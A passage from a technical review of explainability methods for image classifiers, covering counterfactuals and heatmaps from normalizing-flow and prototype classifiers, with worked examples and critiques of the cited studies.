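The counterfactual is g⁻¹(z + α·Δ), where α sets the step size. Hvilshøj and colleagues believe that averaging cancels features unrelated to the class, such as the background or an object's orientation, and leaves only what distinguishes the two classes.

Finding the step to the boundary again takes one line. Write μ_p and μ_q for the class means, w for μ_q − μ_p, and b for −½(μ_p + μ_q) · w. When the classes are equally common, the boundary is where w · z + b = 0. Substituting z + α·Δ for z and solving for α gives

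α₀ = −(w · z + b) / (w · Δ)

In the earlier example with class means (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, the image had the features (0.5, 2). If the average features are (1, 0.5) for A and (−1, −0.5) for B, then w is (−2, 0), b is 0 and Δ is (−2, −1), so α₀ is 0.25. The new features are (0, 1.75), which lie on the boundary. The shortest step to the boundary would have led to (0, 2), but ECINN also lowers the second feature, which has no effect on the choice between A and B.

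If the flow fits the images well and makes few mistakes, the averages lie close to the class means and the two directions are nearly the same. Otherwise, Δ includes any average difference between the two groups of images, even one that the head ignores. Averaging removes attributes that are unrelated to the class, but not those that merely tend to occur with it.

ECINN produces two counterfactual images for each input. The tipping-point counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where both classes are equally probable. It is a minimal correction but may look like a mixture of the two classes. The convincing counterfactual lies far enough beyond the boundary for the target class to get a high probability.

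Hvilshøj and colleagues choose the larger step by a rule of thumb, which they changed between versions of the paper. The preprint uses 4/5 + α₀/2, and the conference version uses α₀ + 4/5 · (1 − α₀). In the example, these steps are 0.925 and 0.85, and they give class B probabilities of 94 and 92 per cent. The newer rule fails when the original is so deep in its own class that adding the whole of Δ doesn't take it across the boundary. In that case α₀ is greater than 1, so the rule gives a step shorter than α₀ and the image never reaches the boundary. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that neither rule guarantees the target class, but report that the classifier did choose it in practice.

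### A planted cue

To test ECINN on data where they knew which pixels indicated the label, Hvilshøj and colleagues built a data set called FakeMNIST. They took images of handwritten digits, gave each a random new label, and marked the label by turning one of ten pixels in the top left corner white. The label was therefore unrelated to the digit and to more than 98 per cent of the pixels. The classifier made no errors on this task.

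In the convincing counterfactuals, the white dot moved to the position for the target class and the digit stayed the same. The tipping-point images had almost no dot, which fits a tie between the two classes.

The result confirms that the method can find a cue as small as one pixel, but it is weaker evidence that irrelevant content stays fixed in general. Because the labels were random, every class contained nearly the same mixture of digits, so the digits almost cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one average from the other. A harder test would include a feature that correlates with the label but that the classifier doesn't use.

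On ordinary handwritten digits, where the classifier had an error of 0.85 per cent, ECINN turned a 3 into each of the other nine digits. The changed digits kept the boldness and tilt of the originals. A person might have read some of the tipping-point images as either digit.

The conference version also compares ECINN with two methods that search for a counterfactual step by step. ECINN took 0.0025 seconds per image, after five seconds of preparation, while the search methods took 16.85 and 21.64 seconds. The search methods' images also looked less natural, with blurring or stray white pixels. However, search methods also work on classifiers that have no inverse, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to train an invertible one.

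### Faces and unrealistic mouths

For a more demanding test, Hvilshøj and colleagues trained flow classifiers on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, with β set to 1. For comparison, they trained Inception-V3, an ordinary image network, on the same portraits. The preprint gives these error rates:

| Label | Flow classifier | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 7.42% | 6.62% |
| High cheekbones | 14.38% | 13.74% |
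| Lipstick | 4.87% | 5.70% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.68% | 10.84% |

The flow classifier was better on lipstick and up to 1.8 percentage points worse on the other labels, so an invertible network can come close to an ordinary one on simple questions about faces. The differences don't measure exactly how much invertibility reduces performance, because Inception-V3 received larger images and the researchers didn't tune its training.

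Hair, skin colour and background stayed much the same when ECINN changed frowning faces into smiling ones or the reverse. But Hvilshøj and colleagues also report that some of the convincing counterfactuals look unrealistic. The method had difficulty opening and closing mouths, and a few pictures had small flaws at the edge.

The classifier gave the target class a probability above 99.99 per cent for every face shown, including the unrealistic ones. The method is designed to produce high confidence, so that confidence isn't evidence that a picture is realistic.

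Hvilshøj and colleagues blame the low resolution of the portraits and the size of their networks, which had about 40 million parameters. They expect that about 200 million parameters would remove the flaws, but they didn't train a network of that size. The step itself may also contribute, because ECINN moves every frowning face in the same direction in feature space and varies only the distance. One average direction may suit some mouths better than others, and a larger network wouldn't necessarily solve that.

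### Heatmaps and the lipstick classifier

A counterfactual also gives a heatmap that marks the important parts of an image. Hvilshøj and colleagues subtract the original image from the counterfactual, pixel by pixel. They take a large difference as a sign that the pixel matters to the decision, and a difference near zero as a sign that changing the pixel would probably not affect the prediction.

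Hvilshøj and colleagues compared these heatmaps with those from four established methods, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference image to the input. On the flow classifiers, the established methods marked pixels scattered across the image, whereas the ECINN heatmap for smiling concentrated on the lips, cheekbones and eyes. The established methods were less noisy on Inception-V3. The researchers suspect that rectified units filter out noise in ordinary networks, while in invertible networks these units occur only inside the coupling layers. They acknowledge that the comparison can't establish the cause, because the networks and the image sizes differed.

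They describe their heatmaps as more faithful than the others, but their evidence is mainly that the heatmaps look more coherent. A scattered heatmap could be correct if the classifier responded to scattered pixels. Changing an input value that the counterfactual leaves alone can also be enough to reverse the decision, as the input (1, 0.5) in the parabola example shows.

The heatmap from the lipstick classifier marked the whole face, not only the lips, and apart from the sign, it was almost identical to the heatmap from the heavy makeup classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to detect makeup in general. They point out that the two labels are almost certain to occur together in the portraits, so a network could do well by using either.

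The heatmap alone doesn't establish that the classifier uses the eyes to detect lipstick, though it may well do so, since a generative classifier can use anything that distinguishes the two groups of faces. If people who wear lipstick usually wear eye makeup too, the average features of the two groups will reflect both, and a step from one average to the other may change the eyes even if the classifier hardly responds to them. Similarly, the block shapes in Sixt and colleagues' pictures changed far more than their influence on the score would suggest.

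One could settle the question by editing only the lips in real portraits, then only the eyes and cheeks, and measuring how the logit changes each time. Hvilshøj and colleagues report no such experiment, and the conference version of their paper omits the heatmaps from its main text.

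## What can be read directly from a flow classifier's feature space?

A flow classifier chooses a class by comparing distances, so those distances can explain the choice without any edits to the features. Mackowiak and colleagues built several such explanations for their ImageNet classifier, using only its class means and likelihoods. They acknowledge that separate algorithms can produce similar explanations for ordinary classifiers.

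### Where an image lies among its likeliest classes

The feature space of this classifier has 150,528 dimensions, so a plot has to leave most of them out. Mackowiak and colleagues draw a horizontal axis through the means of the two most likely classes. The vertical axis shows the image's distance from that line within the subspace spanned by the means of the five most likely classes. A circle around each mean marks where most of that class's Gaussian lies.

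An image inside only one circle clearly fits that circle's class. An image where two circles overlap fits both classes, and an image far from every circle fits none. Class probabilities alone can't distinguish the last two cases.

An image that fits neither class can still lie inside a circle on the plot, because the plot leaves out the other 150,000 or so dimensions, where the image may be far from normal. Checking this requires the full likelihood, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

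A classifier can also be confident about an image that is not typical of its class. If the class means are at 1 and −1 on the horizontal axis, an image at 1 gets a probability of 88 per cent for the first class. An image at 5 gets 99.995 per cent, although it is four standard deviations from that mean. Mackowiak and colleagues saw this when they plotted the paths of adversarial attacks. Confidence was highest away from the target class's mean, and attacks that aimed for the highest confidence ended far outside the region of normal images.

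For a smaller problem, they selected ten classes, forced their means to lie in a plane, and retrained the network, which reached 90 per cent accuracy. A plot of this plane shows everything that affects the choice of class, with the plane divided into ten polygons, one per class. The plot describes the retrained classifier, not the original one with 1,000 classes.

### How the distance between classes builds in uncertainty

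Mackowiak and colleagues found that the means of similar classes lie close together and those of dissimilar classes far apart. Dog breeds, for example, form a large cluster. The distance between two means also determines the expected uncertainty in deciding between the two classes.

To see why, take two equally common classes whose means are Δ apart. Only an image's position along the line between the means affects the choice. Under the model, images of the first class are spread around their own mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is Δ/2 away. The model expects an image to fall on the wrong side whenever it strays more than Δ/2 towards the other class. The probability of this is

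expected uncertainty = 1 − Φ(Δ/2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give this formula for the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on two such classes. It is also the average probability that the model gives to the less likely class. At any point, that probability is the share of the model's own images there that belong to the less likely class, and averaging these shares gives the overall share on the wrong side. Mackowiak and colleagues calculate the average with an integral over all confidence levels, which works out to the same value.

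| Distance between means | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.1% |

Mackowiak and colleagues report an expected uncertainty of 20 per cent between tabby cats and tiger cats, which corresponds to means only about 1.7 apart. Decisions between similar classes are uncertain on average but not for every image, so their conclusion that such decisions will always be uncertain is too strong. For example, an image 3 units on the tabby side of the boundary gets a probability of about 99 per cent for tabby, though few tabbies lie that far out under the model.

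Theisen and colleagues proved that an invertible map leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged. The 20 per cent therefore applies to the images the model would generate as well as to their features. It applies to real cat images only as far as the model describes them correctly. The absolute distances also depend on how the network was trained. Mackowiak and colleagues had to soften the labels to stop the means from drifting apart, so the order of the distances is probably more informative than their exact size.

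*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that Gaussians must overlap to represent ambiguous inputs, but that overlap also makes them describe the data less closely. Placing the means far apart avoids this problem but leaves no place for an image that fits both classes well.

### Splitting the decision over the image

The third kind of explanation is a heatmap that shows how much each region of the image contributed. The network's last convolutional layer produces 3,072 channels of 7 by 7 values. A discrete cosine transform then converts the 49 values in each channel into 49 coefficients. The first is proportional to the channel's average, which is all an ordinary network would keep, and the rest record how the values vary across the image.

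The transform preserves distances. Take a channel with just two positions, holding the values a and b. The transform replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, whose squares add up to a² + b², as before. Mackowiak and colleagues can therefore subtract a class mean from the features, undo the transform, and get a difference vector w for each of the 49 positions, such that

‖z − μ_y‖² = Σ ‖w at position (k, l)‖²

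The log-density of the features under class y is minus half this sum, plus a constant, so it splits exactly into 49 parts, one for each position.

The class probability is harder to split. Its logarithm is

log p(y | x) = log p(z | y) − log S

when the classes are equally common, where S is the sum of p(z | k) over all classes k. The first term splits over positions, but log S is the logarithm of a sum and has no natural division. Mackowiak and colleagues divide it among the positions by a rule that they chose for good contrast. Spreading it evenly made the differences between classes hard to see. Whatever the rule, the 49 values add up to log p(y | x), and in this sense the heatmap is an exact decomposition of the output.

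But the choice of rule can change what the heatmap seems to show. Suppose two positions contribute −1 and −5 to the log-density of class A, and −3 and −5 to that of class B. The totals are −6 and −8, log S is −5.87, and A's probability is 88 per cent. If we divide log S evenly, A's heatmap has the values 1.94 and −2.06, so the first position seems to support A and the second to oppose it. If we assign all of log S to the second position, the values are −1 and 0.87, so the first position seems to oppose A and the second to support it. Both heatmaps add up to −0.13, the logarithm of A's probability.

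Subtracting B's map from A's removes the problem, because log S is the same for both classes. The difference is 2 at the first position and 0 at the second under either rule. A map explaining why the classifier ranked A above B is therefore better defined than one explaining why it chose A.

In one of the published examples, the heatmaps for bow tie and sunglasses pick out those objects, while the one for suit covers a large area. In another, a bird's head counts towards limpkin and its feathers more towards eagle or vulture. The maps for two dog breeds cover the same area, which suggests one dog of ambiguous breed, while the map for soccer ball lies elsewhere. These examples look sensible, but they are a small selection, and Mackowiak and colleagues did not test the maps on a classifier whose cues they already knew.

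They also produce a salience map, which is meant to show where the image contains the most information. The map is not exact in the same way, because it averages over the classes separately at each position, and the logarithms of those averages do not sum to the logarithm of the whole density. It also omits the volume correction that the image's density requires.

### Why a bright region may reflect pixels elsewhere

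The heatmap is exact for positions in the last layer, but people view it overlaid on the image. Each of the 49 positions lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A position also responds to pixels outside its square, because the convolutions mix neighbouring regions at every layer. The region of pixels that can affect a position, called its receptive field, can be up to 538 pixels wide in this network. The image is 224 pixels wide, so a position near the centre can in principle respond to all of it.

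Mackowiak and colleagues found that most of the influence comes from closer by, within a region about two squares wide at low β, but their measurements are averages over many images and don't rule out a distant influence in a particular one. A bright square over a dog's head therefore shows that the features at that position fit the class, but not that the pixels of the head made them fit.

Prototype networks have the same difficulty. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that the heatmaps of earlier designs are misleading because they seem to mark part of an object, when the comparison uses the whole image. Peters (2022), in *Extending explainability of generative classifiers with prototypical parts*, avoids much of this problem by cutting the image into segments before passing them through a pretrained invertible network. Clusters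 of segments become the prototypes, and a linear layer turns similarities to them into class scores. This reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Prototypes as distributions

ProtoFlow, the invertible prototype network from *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, gives each class several Gaussians instead of one. Each Gaussian is a prototype with its own mean, weight and variances, and a class's score is the weighted sum of its Gaussians' densities. Different prototypes are meant to capture different versions of a class, such as birds in flight and birds on a branch.

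Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues argue that a prototype should be a distribution because a single point is hard to interpret. A picture of a blue jay could stand for the bird's colour, shape or feather texture. If we draw several points from a distribution and invert them, the images show which properties stay the same and which vary.

This flexibility makes the head more complicated. When the Gaussians have different variances, the boundaries between them are curved, and a class with ten prototypes has no single mean to measure distance from. ProtoFlow is also not strictly one-to-one. Its flow backbone, DenseFlow, adds random numbers to the features as an image passes through. The same image therefore gets a different feature vector on each pass, though each vector still maps back to one image. The test results average 100 passes.

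| Data set | ProtoFlow | Earlier flow (γ = 1) | ProtoPNet | Strong ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 89.7% | 84.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 57.4% | | 96.1% |
| Oxford pets | 53.6% | | | 99.2% |
| CUB birds | 50.6% | | 76.4% | |

ProtoFlow outperforms earlier flow classifiers, but it started from a flow pretrained on ImageNet, so the prototypes may not explain the improvement. It does much worse on the two harder data sets, partly because of low image resolution. On the birds, it received images of 64 by 64 pixels, while ProtoPNet, the original network to explain images by prototypical parts, received images of 224 by 224.

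Most of the prototypes turned out to be unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, removing 90 per cent of them lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The model started with ten prototypes per class, so this left about one per class, which is close to the ordinary Gaussian mixture. On CIFAR-10, removing 78 per cent lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. But on handwritten digits, removing about half of them lowered accuracy from 99.4 to 96.3 per cent.

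The image at a prototype's mean can give a misleading impression of the rest of the prototype. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues trained ProtoFlow with and without a term that encourages it to treat altered versions of an image alike. With the term, the images at the prototype means looked fairly good, but random samples from the same prototypes were mostly noise. Without it, the mean images were blurry and uninformative, but the samples looked realistic and matched their class, possibly because the training images lay closer to the means in this model. Drawing only from near the mean improves the noisy samples, but they then no longer represent the whole prototype.

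ProtoFlow also produces heatmaps of parts. For each patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the image under study, it pastes the patch into the average of all training images and records the prototype's density for the result. Adding pixels in the order given by the heatmap raised the density much faster than adding them in random order. But the method treats patches as independent, and Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues describe it as approximate and post hoc, since the network's output always depends on the full image.

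They had considered building on Mackowiak and colleagues' classifier but couldn't reproduce its accuracy. On ImageNet, they measured 25.3 per cent at β = 1 instead of the reported 67.3, and less than 1 per cent for β from 2 to 16. Only the version trained solely on the class term came close, with 74.4 per cent. Results near zero suggest a fault in the released models or code more than a weakness in the idea. Still, the heatmaps and class distances come from these models, and it is unclear whether anyone else can reproduce those results.

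### The same readings without an invertible network

Distinguishing an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither doesn't require an inverse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* does it with an ordinary residual network, fitting one Gaussian per class to the features after training. *probly* (2026), which describes software for measuring uncertainty, explains that spread-out class probabilities indicate an ambiguous input, while a low feature density indicates an unfamiliar one. Such a network has class means too, so one can also compare the distances between classes.

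An ordinary network can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) calls this feature collapse and counters it with a penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* instead limits how far each layer can stretch its input. Together with the residual connections, this roughly preserves distances between inputs. An invertible network can't give two different inputs identical features, but it can give them very similar ones, so it may also need such limits.

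Ordinary networks can also produce heatmaps that add up exactly. A ResNet-50 averages each of its final channels over 49 positions and then takes a weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so each logit is a sum of 49 contributions plus a constant. Class activation mapping, an established heatmap method, uses this sum. The flow's difference map between two classes is similar, because the class means differ mostly in the channel averages. Unlike the ResNet, the flow also measures how well each position fits a class in absolute terms.

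*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) lists several networks that use Gaussian prototypes but are not invertible. *ProtoVAE*, by Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, learns prototypes with a variational autoencoder, whose separate decoder turns them into images. The inverse does make a difference here, because a decoder's image only approximates what the classifier represents.

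Chen, Inouye and Gao obtain heatmaps from a different kind of generative classifier. A tokenizer first converts the image into 680 tokens from a fixed codebook, arranged in grids from coarse to fine. Different images can produce the same tokens, so this step isn't invertible. An autoregressive model then predicts each grid from the class and the coarser grids. For each class, the classifier adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens to get the image's log-likelihood, and it picks the class with the highest total.

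The score of a token for class y is

log p(token | coarser grids, y) − log p(token | coarser grids)

which is positive if knowing the class makes the token easier to predict. A token with probability 0.2 given "little blue heron" and 0.05 without a class scores log 4, or 1.39. Subtracting the scores for another class, such as goose, gives a map of why the model preferred the heron. If the classes are equally common, this map adds up exactly to the difference between the two log-probabilities. It has the same kind of exactness as the flow's difference map, without an invertible network.

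Chen, Inouye and Gao also tested their maps numerically. They added tokens in order of their scores, or removed them, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A good map makes the probability rise quickly when tokens are added and fall quickly when they are removed. They compared the results with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate importance from thousands of altered inputs:

| Classifier and test | Token map | LIME | SHAP |
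|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning: adding (higher is better) | 0.845 | 0.979 | 0.853 |
| Before fine-tuning: removing (lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.192 | 0.432 |
| After fine-tuning: adding | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.902 |
| After fine-tuning: removing | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.746 |

The fine-tuning trains the model to make images more likely under the right class and less likely under a wrong one. The token map, which takes only two passes through the model, was clearly worse than LIME before fine-tuning and slightly better afterwards. But removing a token in this test only drops its term from the sum, and the other terms keep the values they had when the token was present. The test therefore shows whether the map ranks the terms well, not what the classifier would do if that part of the image were missing.

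The same study compares several kinds of classifier on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 51.1% | 9 |
| Diffusion | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive, basic | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| Autoregressive, improved | 89.3% | 4,649 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 4 |

The flow needs by far the least computation of the generative classifiers because a single pass gives the distances to all class means, while the others evaluate the image separately for each class. The improved autoregressive version saves time by ruling out most classes from the coarse grids alone. Its accuracy is close to that of the diffusion classifier. Only the flow's low score conflicts with the original results.

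The improved version also averages the likelihood over slightly noisy copies of the image's encoding. Chen, Inouye and Gao added this averaging because a small amount of noise changed 69 per cent of the tokens while the picture looked almost the same. A map for one set of tokens therefore doesn't exactly decompose the averaged decision, and two nearly identical images may have quite different tokens.

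Token scores also depend on the order of prediction. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) found, in a related model, that leaving out the last tokens reduced accuracy less than leaving out the first. With one tokenizer, the classifier did best with only about the first 200 of 256 tokens. This is probably because early tokens already contain much of the information that later ones would add. If the coarse grids show that the bird is a heron, the tokens for its beak may score close to zero, even though the beak alone would have been enough to identify it.

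## Can an invertible network explain an ordinary classifier?

Making a classifier invertible usually lowers its accuracy, and it doesn't help anyone who needs to understand a classifier that is already in use. Several groups therefore leave the classifier unchanged and use a separate invertible network to explain it. Some apply this network to the hidden features, the numbers that one of the classifier's inner layers computes, and others apply it to the image.

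### Translating hidden features into concepts

A single hidden feature rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. A concept such as colour usually involves many features, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) use an invertible network T to turn the hidden features z into the same number of new values, arranged in groups called factors. Training makes each factor represent one concept, except for a residual factor that holds whatever remains. A researcher can change one factor, run T backwards, and pass the resulting hidden features through the rest of the classifier.

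Pairs of images define the concepts. For the concept "digit", the two images might show the same digit in different colours. Let z and z′ be the hidden features of a pair that shares concept F, and let Tₖ be factor k. The loss for the pair is the sum of three terms:

L₁ = Σ ‖Tₖ(z)‖² − log |det J(z)|

L₂ = Σ ‖Tₖ(z′)‖² − log |det J(z′)|, leaving factor F out of the sum

L₃ = ‖T_F(z′) − σ T_F(z)‖² / (1 − σ²)

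L₁ is the usual loss of a normalizing flow without the factor of ½, which only rescales the result. L₃ pulls the shared factor of the second image towards σ times its value in the first, where σ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose σ is 0.9 and a factor is a single number, 1 for the first image and −1 for the second. The second value adds 1.9²/0.19 = 19 to the loss if the images share this concept, but only 1 if they don't.

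Esser and colleagues decide how many values each factor gets by measuring how strongly the hidden features of paired images correlate. They tested this on randomly coloured digits with two networks that each had 64 hidden features. In the classifier, the digit got 22 values and colour got 11. The other network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then redraws it, so it needs the colour. There, the digit got 12 values and colour got 19.

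To find out what the digit classifier responds to, the researchers changed one factor at a time in random steps and recorded the output. Changing the digit factor changed the predicted class, but changing the colour factor had almost no effect. The output of a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was sensitive to roundness but not to greyness. To define roundness, they used a style-transfer program to redraw the training images in the styles of two sketches, one with round curves and one with angular ones, so "roundness" here means whatever differed between the two sets of redrawn images.

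Concepts that occur together in the data are hard to separate. Esser and colleagues edited images of faces without using labelled pairs, by moving along the average difference between people with and without beards. In three of the four series they show, the person's gender changed as well.

For a classifier, the method also produces no pictures, because the inverse of T only leads back to hidden features.

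### Sampling what a layer discards

The same group added a way to picture a layer's hidden features in *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020). Many different images can give a layer the same features, and the method produces a random sample of those images.

It first trains an autoencoder on the images, independently of the classifier. Its code c contains nearly everything needed to redraw the image, including what the classifier's layer has discarded. An invertible network t then turns c into a vector v of the same length, using the hidden features z as an additional input. Its loss is

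½ ‖t(c | z)‖² − log |det J|

plus a constant, which makes v follow a standard normal distribution whatever z is. Ideally, v then contains only the information that z lacks. To see what a layer has kept of a photograph, one computes z, draws v at random, runs t backwards to get a code, and has the autoencoder turn the code into a picture. Repeating this with new values of v gives a set of pictures. If the layer recorded an object's shape but not its colour, the pictures would show the same shape in different colours.

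On AlexNet, Rombach and colleagues compared their pictures with those of an earlier method that trains a network to reconstruct the image directly from z. At the last convolutional layer, the two had similar FID scores, 23.6 and 25.2. At the output, where little information about the image remains, their score was 27.4 and the earlier method's was 352.6. FID measures only how realistic the pictures are, so these scores don't establish that they have the right hidden features. Running the pictures through the classifier again can test that.

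They then applied the method to FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition network. Faces sampled from deeper layers varied more, particularly in pose, as one would hope from a network that identifies people. But if the person in the original image wore glasses, so did the sampled faces at every layer. Rombach and colleagues conclude that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity and may fail to recognize someone who puts them on.

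The samples alone don't prove this, because t also learns which attributes occur together. If a layer recorded only beards, and nearly everyone with a beard in the training data was a man, the samples for a bearded face would nearly all be men. In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers replaced one attribute of a face with that of another person, redrew the face, and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The average distance was 1.06 for gender and 1.00 for glasses, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age and smile. This supports their conclusion, but some of each distance may come from the autoencoder's imperfect redrawing, and the published comparison has no figure for a face redrawn without changes.

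The method also reproduced a known result. Earlier research had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, and that training on stylized images, which have misleading textures, makes them rely more on shape. Rombach and colleagues sampled pictures from the last hidden layer of both kinds of ResNet-50. When the input was a patch of pure texture, the standard network's samples showed the corresponding object. When the input was a stylized photograph, only the samples from the network trained on stylized images showed the right object. Both cases used the same autoencoder, so differences between the samples must come from the classifiers (or from training t separately for each). This comparison is more convincing than pictures from a single classifier.

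### Following the gradient in a flow's feature space

The most direct way to look for a counterfactual is to compute the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the pixels, change the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. With an ordinary classifier, this usually produces an adversarial example, which looks to a person like the original image with faint noise.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, run the same search in the feature space of a normalizing flow, which they train separately from the classifier. If h is the flow's inverse, so that x = h(z), the procedure is:

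1. Compute the flow's features z for the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's score for h(z) with respect to z.
3. Move z a small step along this gradient.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives the target class the desired probability, such as 99 per cent, and return h(z).

Sixt and colleagues could use a formula because their head was linear. This method needs a search, but it works with any classifier that has gradients, and with networks that predict a number instead of a class.

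The two searches differ by one matrix. Let ∇f be the gradient with respect to the pixels and λ the step size. To a first approximation, one step changes the image by

λ ∇f in pixel space, and by λ J Jᵀ ∇f in the flow's feature space

where J is the Jacobian of h, and Jᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. J Jᵀ enlarges the gradient in directions in which the flow's images vary a lot and shrinks it in directions in which they hardly vary.

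Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 across the training images. The classifier's logit is x₁ + 10x₂, and the large weight on x₂ did no harm in training because x₂ hardly varied. The shortest change in pixel space that raises the logit by 2 is about (0.02, 0.20), which moves x₂ by 20 standard deviations. A flow that fits the data would have x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.01z₂, so J Jᵀ turns the gradient (1, 10) into (1, 0.001). Raising the logit by 2 along this direction changes the pixels by about (1.98, 0.002), which moves x₂ by only 0.2 standard deviations.

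For real images, the argument relies on the manifold hypothesis, which is that images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of possible pixel values. Training images give a classifier little information about how to behave off this surface, so its gradient there is largely arbitrary and often points away from the surface. A well-trained flow has to squeeze its Gaussian, which is equally wide in all directions, into the thin region around the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that as this region thins, the entries of J Jᵀ for directions away from the surface shrink to zero.

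This result holds in a limit and assumes that the flow fits the data closely. Nobody can measure that fit exactly for photographs, because their true distribution is unknown. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Flows therefore probably suppress noise better than they suppress implausible objects.

### Tests on a helix, faces and X-rays

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested the method on points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could calculate the distance to the data exactly. The classifier had to distinguish the upper half of the helix from the lower half. In 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the ordinary search and 0.01 for the search through the flow.

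They then explained four ordinary networks:

| Network's task | Performance | Change in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% accuracy | the top of a 4 closes to form a 9 |
| Blond hair | 94% accuracy | the hair becomes lighter |
| Enlarged heart on chest X-rays | 86% accuracy | the centre brightens and the heart looks larger |
| Counting people in a shopping mall | typical error 0.63 people | people appear or disappear |

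The ordinary search produced unstructured noise in all four cases.

To check these impressions without a user study, they trained a second, simpler classifier for each of the first three tasks. These classifiers assigned the flow's counterfactuals to the target class much more often than they did the adversarial examples. The training images most similar to the counterfactuals also belonged to the target class more often than those most similar to the adversarial examples.

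These tests show that the images have moved towards the target class, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Suppose the first classifier recognized blond hair by a watermark that the second one ignored. A faithful counterfactual would change the watermark, leave the hair dark, and fail the test. An image with the hair changed too would pass, even though the hair did not affect the first classifier's decision.

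### How much of the picture comes from the flow

In the two-pixel example, the flow almost hides the classifier's weight of 10 on x₂. That weight would matter if a new camera made x₂ vary more. The adversarial example shows it, but in a form that people find hard to read.

An inaccurate flow also changes the explanation. If it treated x₂ as having a standard deviation of 0.1, the search would follow the direction (1, 0.1), and raising the logit by 2 would change the pixels by (1, 0.1) instead of (1.98, 0.002). The classifier gives both counterfactuals the same score, but they suggest different reasons for it.

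Keeping the classifier's accuracy therefore means relying on how a second model represents the data. Flow-based classifiers have a similar problem, since their counterfactuals also include changes that are only correlated with the class. But when the classifier and the flow are separate, researchers can replace one and keep the other. If the counterfactuals change when only the flow is replaced, at least part of the explanation depends on the flow. Any differences between the counterfactuals of two classifiers tested with the same flow come from the classifiers.

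*Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (a 2021 paper on training with altered images) uses nearly the same search for a different purpose. It searches a flow's feature space for small changes that make a classifier fail, and treats the results as adversarial examples that look like real data. Whether such an image is a counterfactual or an adversarial example depends on what it shows. If the classifier calls a person blond but the hair is still dark, the classifier is wrong and the image is an adversarial example.

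### Approximate inverses and the galaxy classifier

Every layer of a flow has as many dimensions as the image, so large images take a lot of memory. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also tried autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from a shorter code. With a GAN, they made counterfactual portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise follows the gradient through any generative model that can encode an image.

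These models have only an approximate inverse, so they can alter the image before the search begins. In one portrait shown by Dombrowski and colleagues, the GAN failed to reproduce an arm, and backgrounds changed more with the GAN than with a flow. An exactly invertible flow starts from the original image, so every visible change comes from the search.

The galaxy classifier of Cao and colleagues needs only a small flow because it compresses the image first. The flow is the last stage of the classifier itself. An encoder reduces a 256-by-256-pixel image to 32 numbers. The flow receives 24 of them, and the other 8 are meant to hold information irrelevant to the class. After the edit, a decoder generates the counterfactual image from all 32 numbers.

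On a dataset of 17,736 telescope images in ten classes, the classifier was about 80 per cent accurate. It correctly classified 93 per cent of the round galaxies in the test set, but only 54 per cent of the cigar-shaped ones and 41 per cent of the disturbed ones. The counterfactuals had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96, where 1 means identical. A high score is good if only relevant details change, but the score is also high when almost nothing changes, as with the spiral galaxies whose arms the encoder had removed.

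The finished pictures also look sharper than the decoder's output, because Cao and colleagues subtract the decoded original from the decoded counterfactual and add the difference to the real photograph. Fine details such as spiral arms therefore come from the photograph, even when they were not in the flow's input. The study reports accuracy and similarity, but not how often the classifier assigns the finished pictures to the intended class.

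### Correcting a classifier with counterexamples

If counterfactuals reveal what a classifier relies on, they should help people correct it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) test this in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. A classifier behaves similarly if it recognizes smiles by a copyright tag that happens to appear on most pictures of smiling people.

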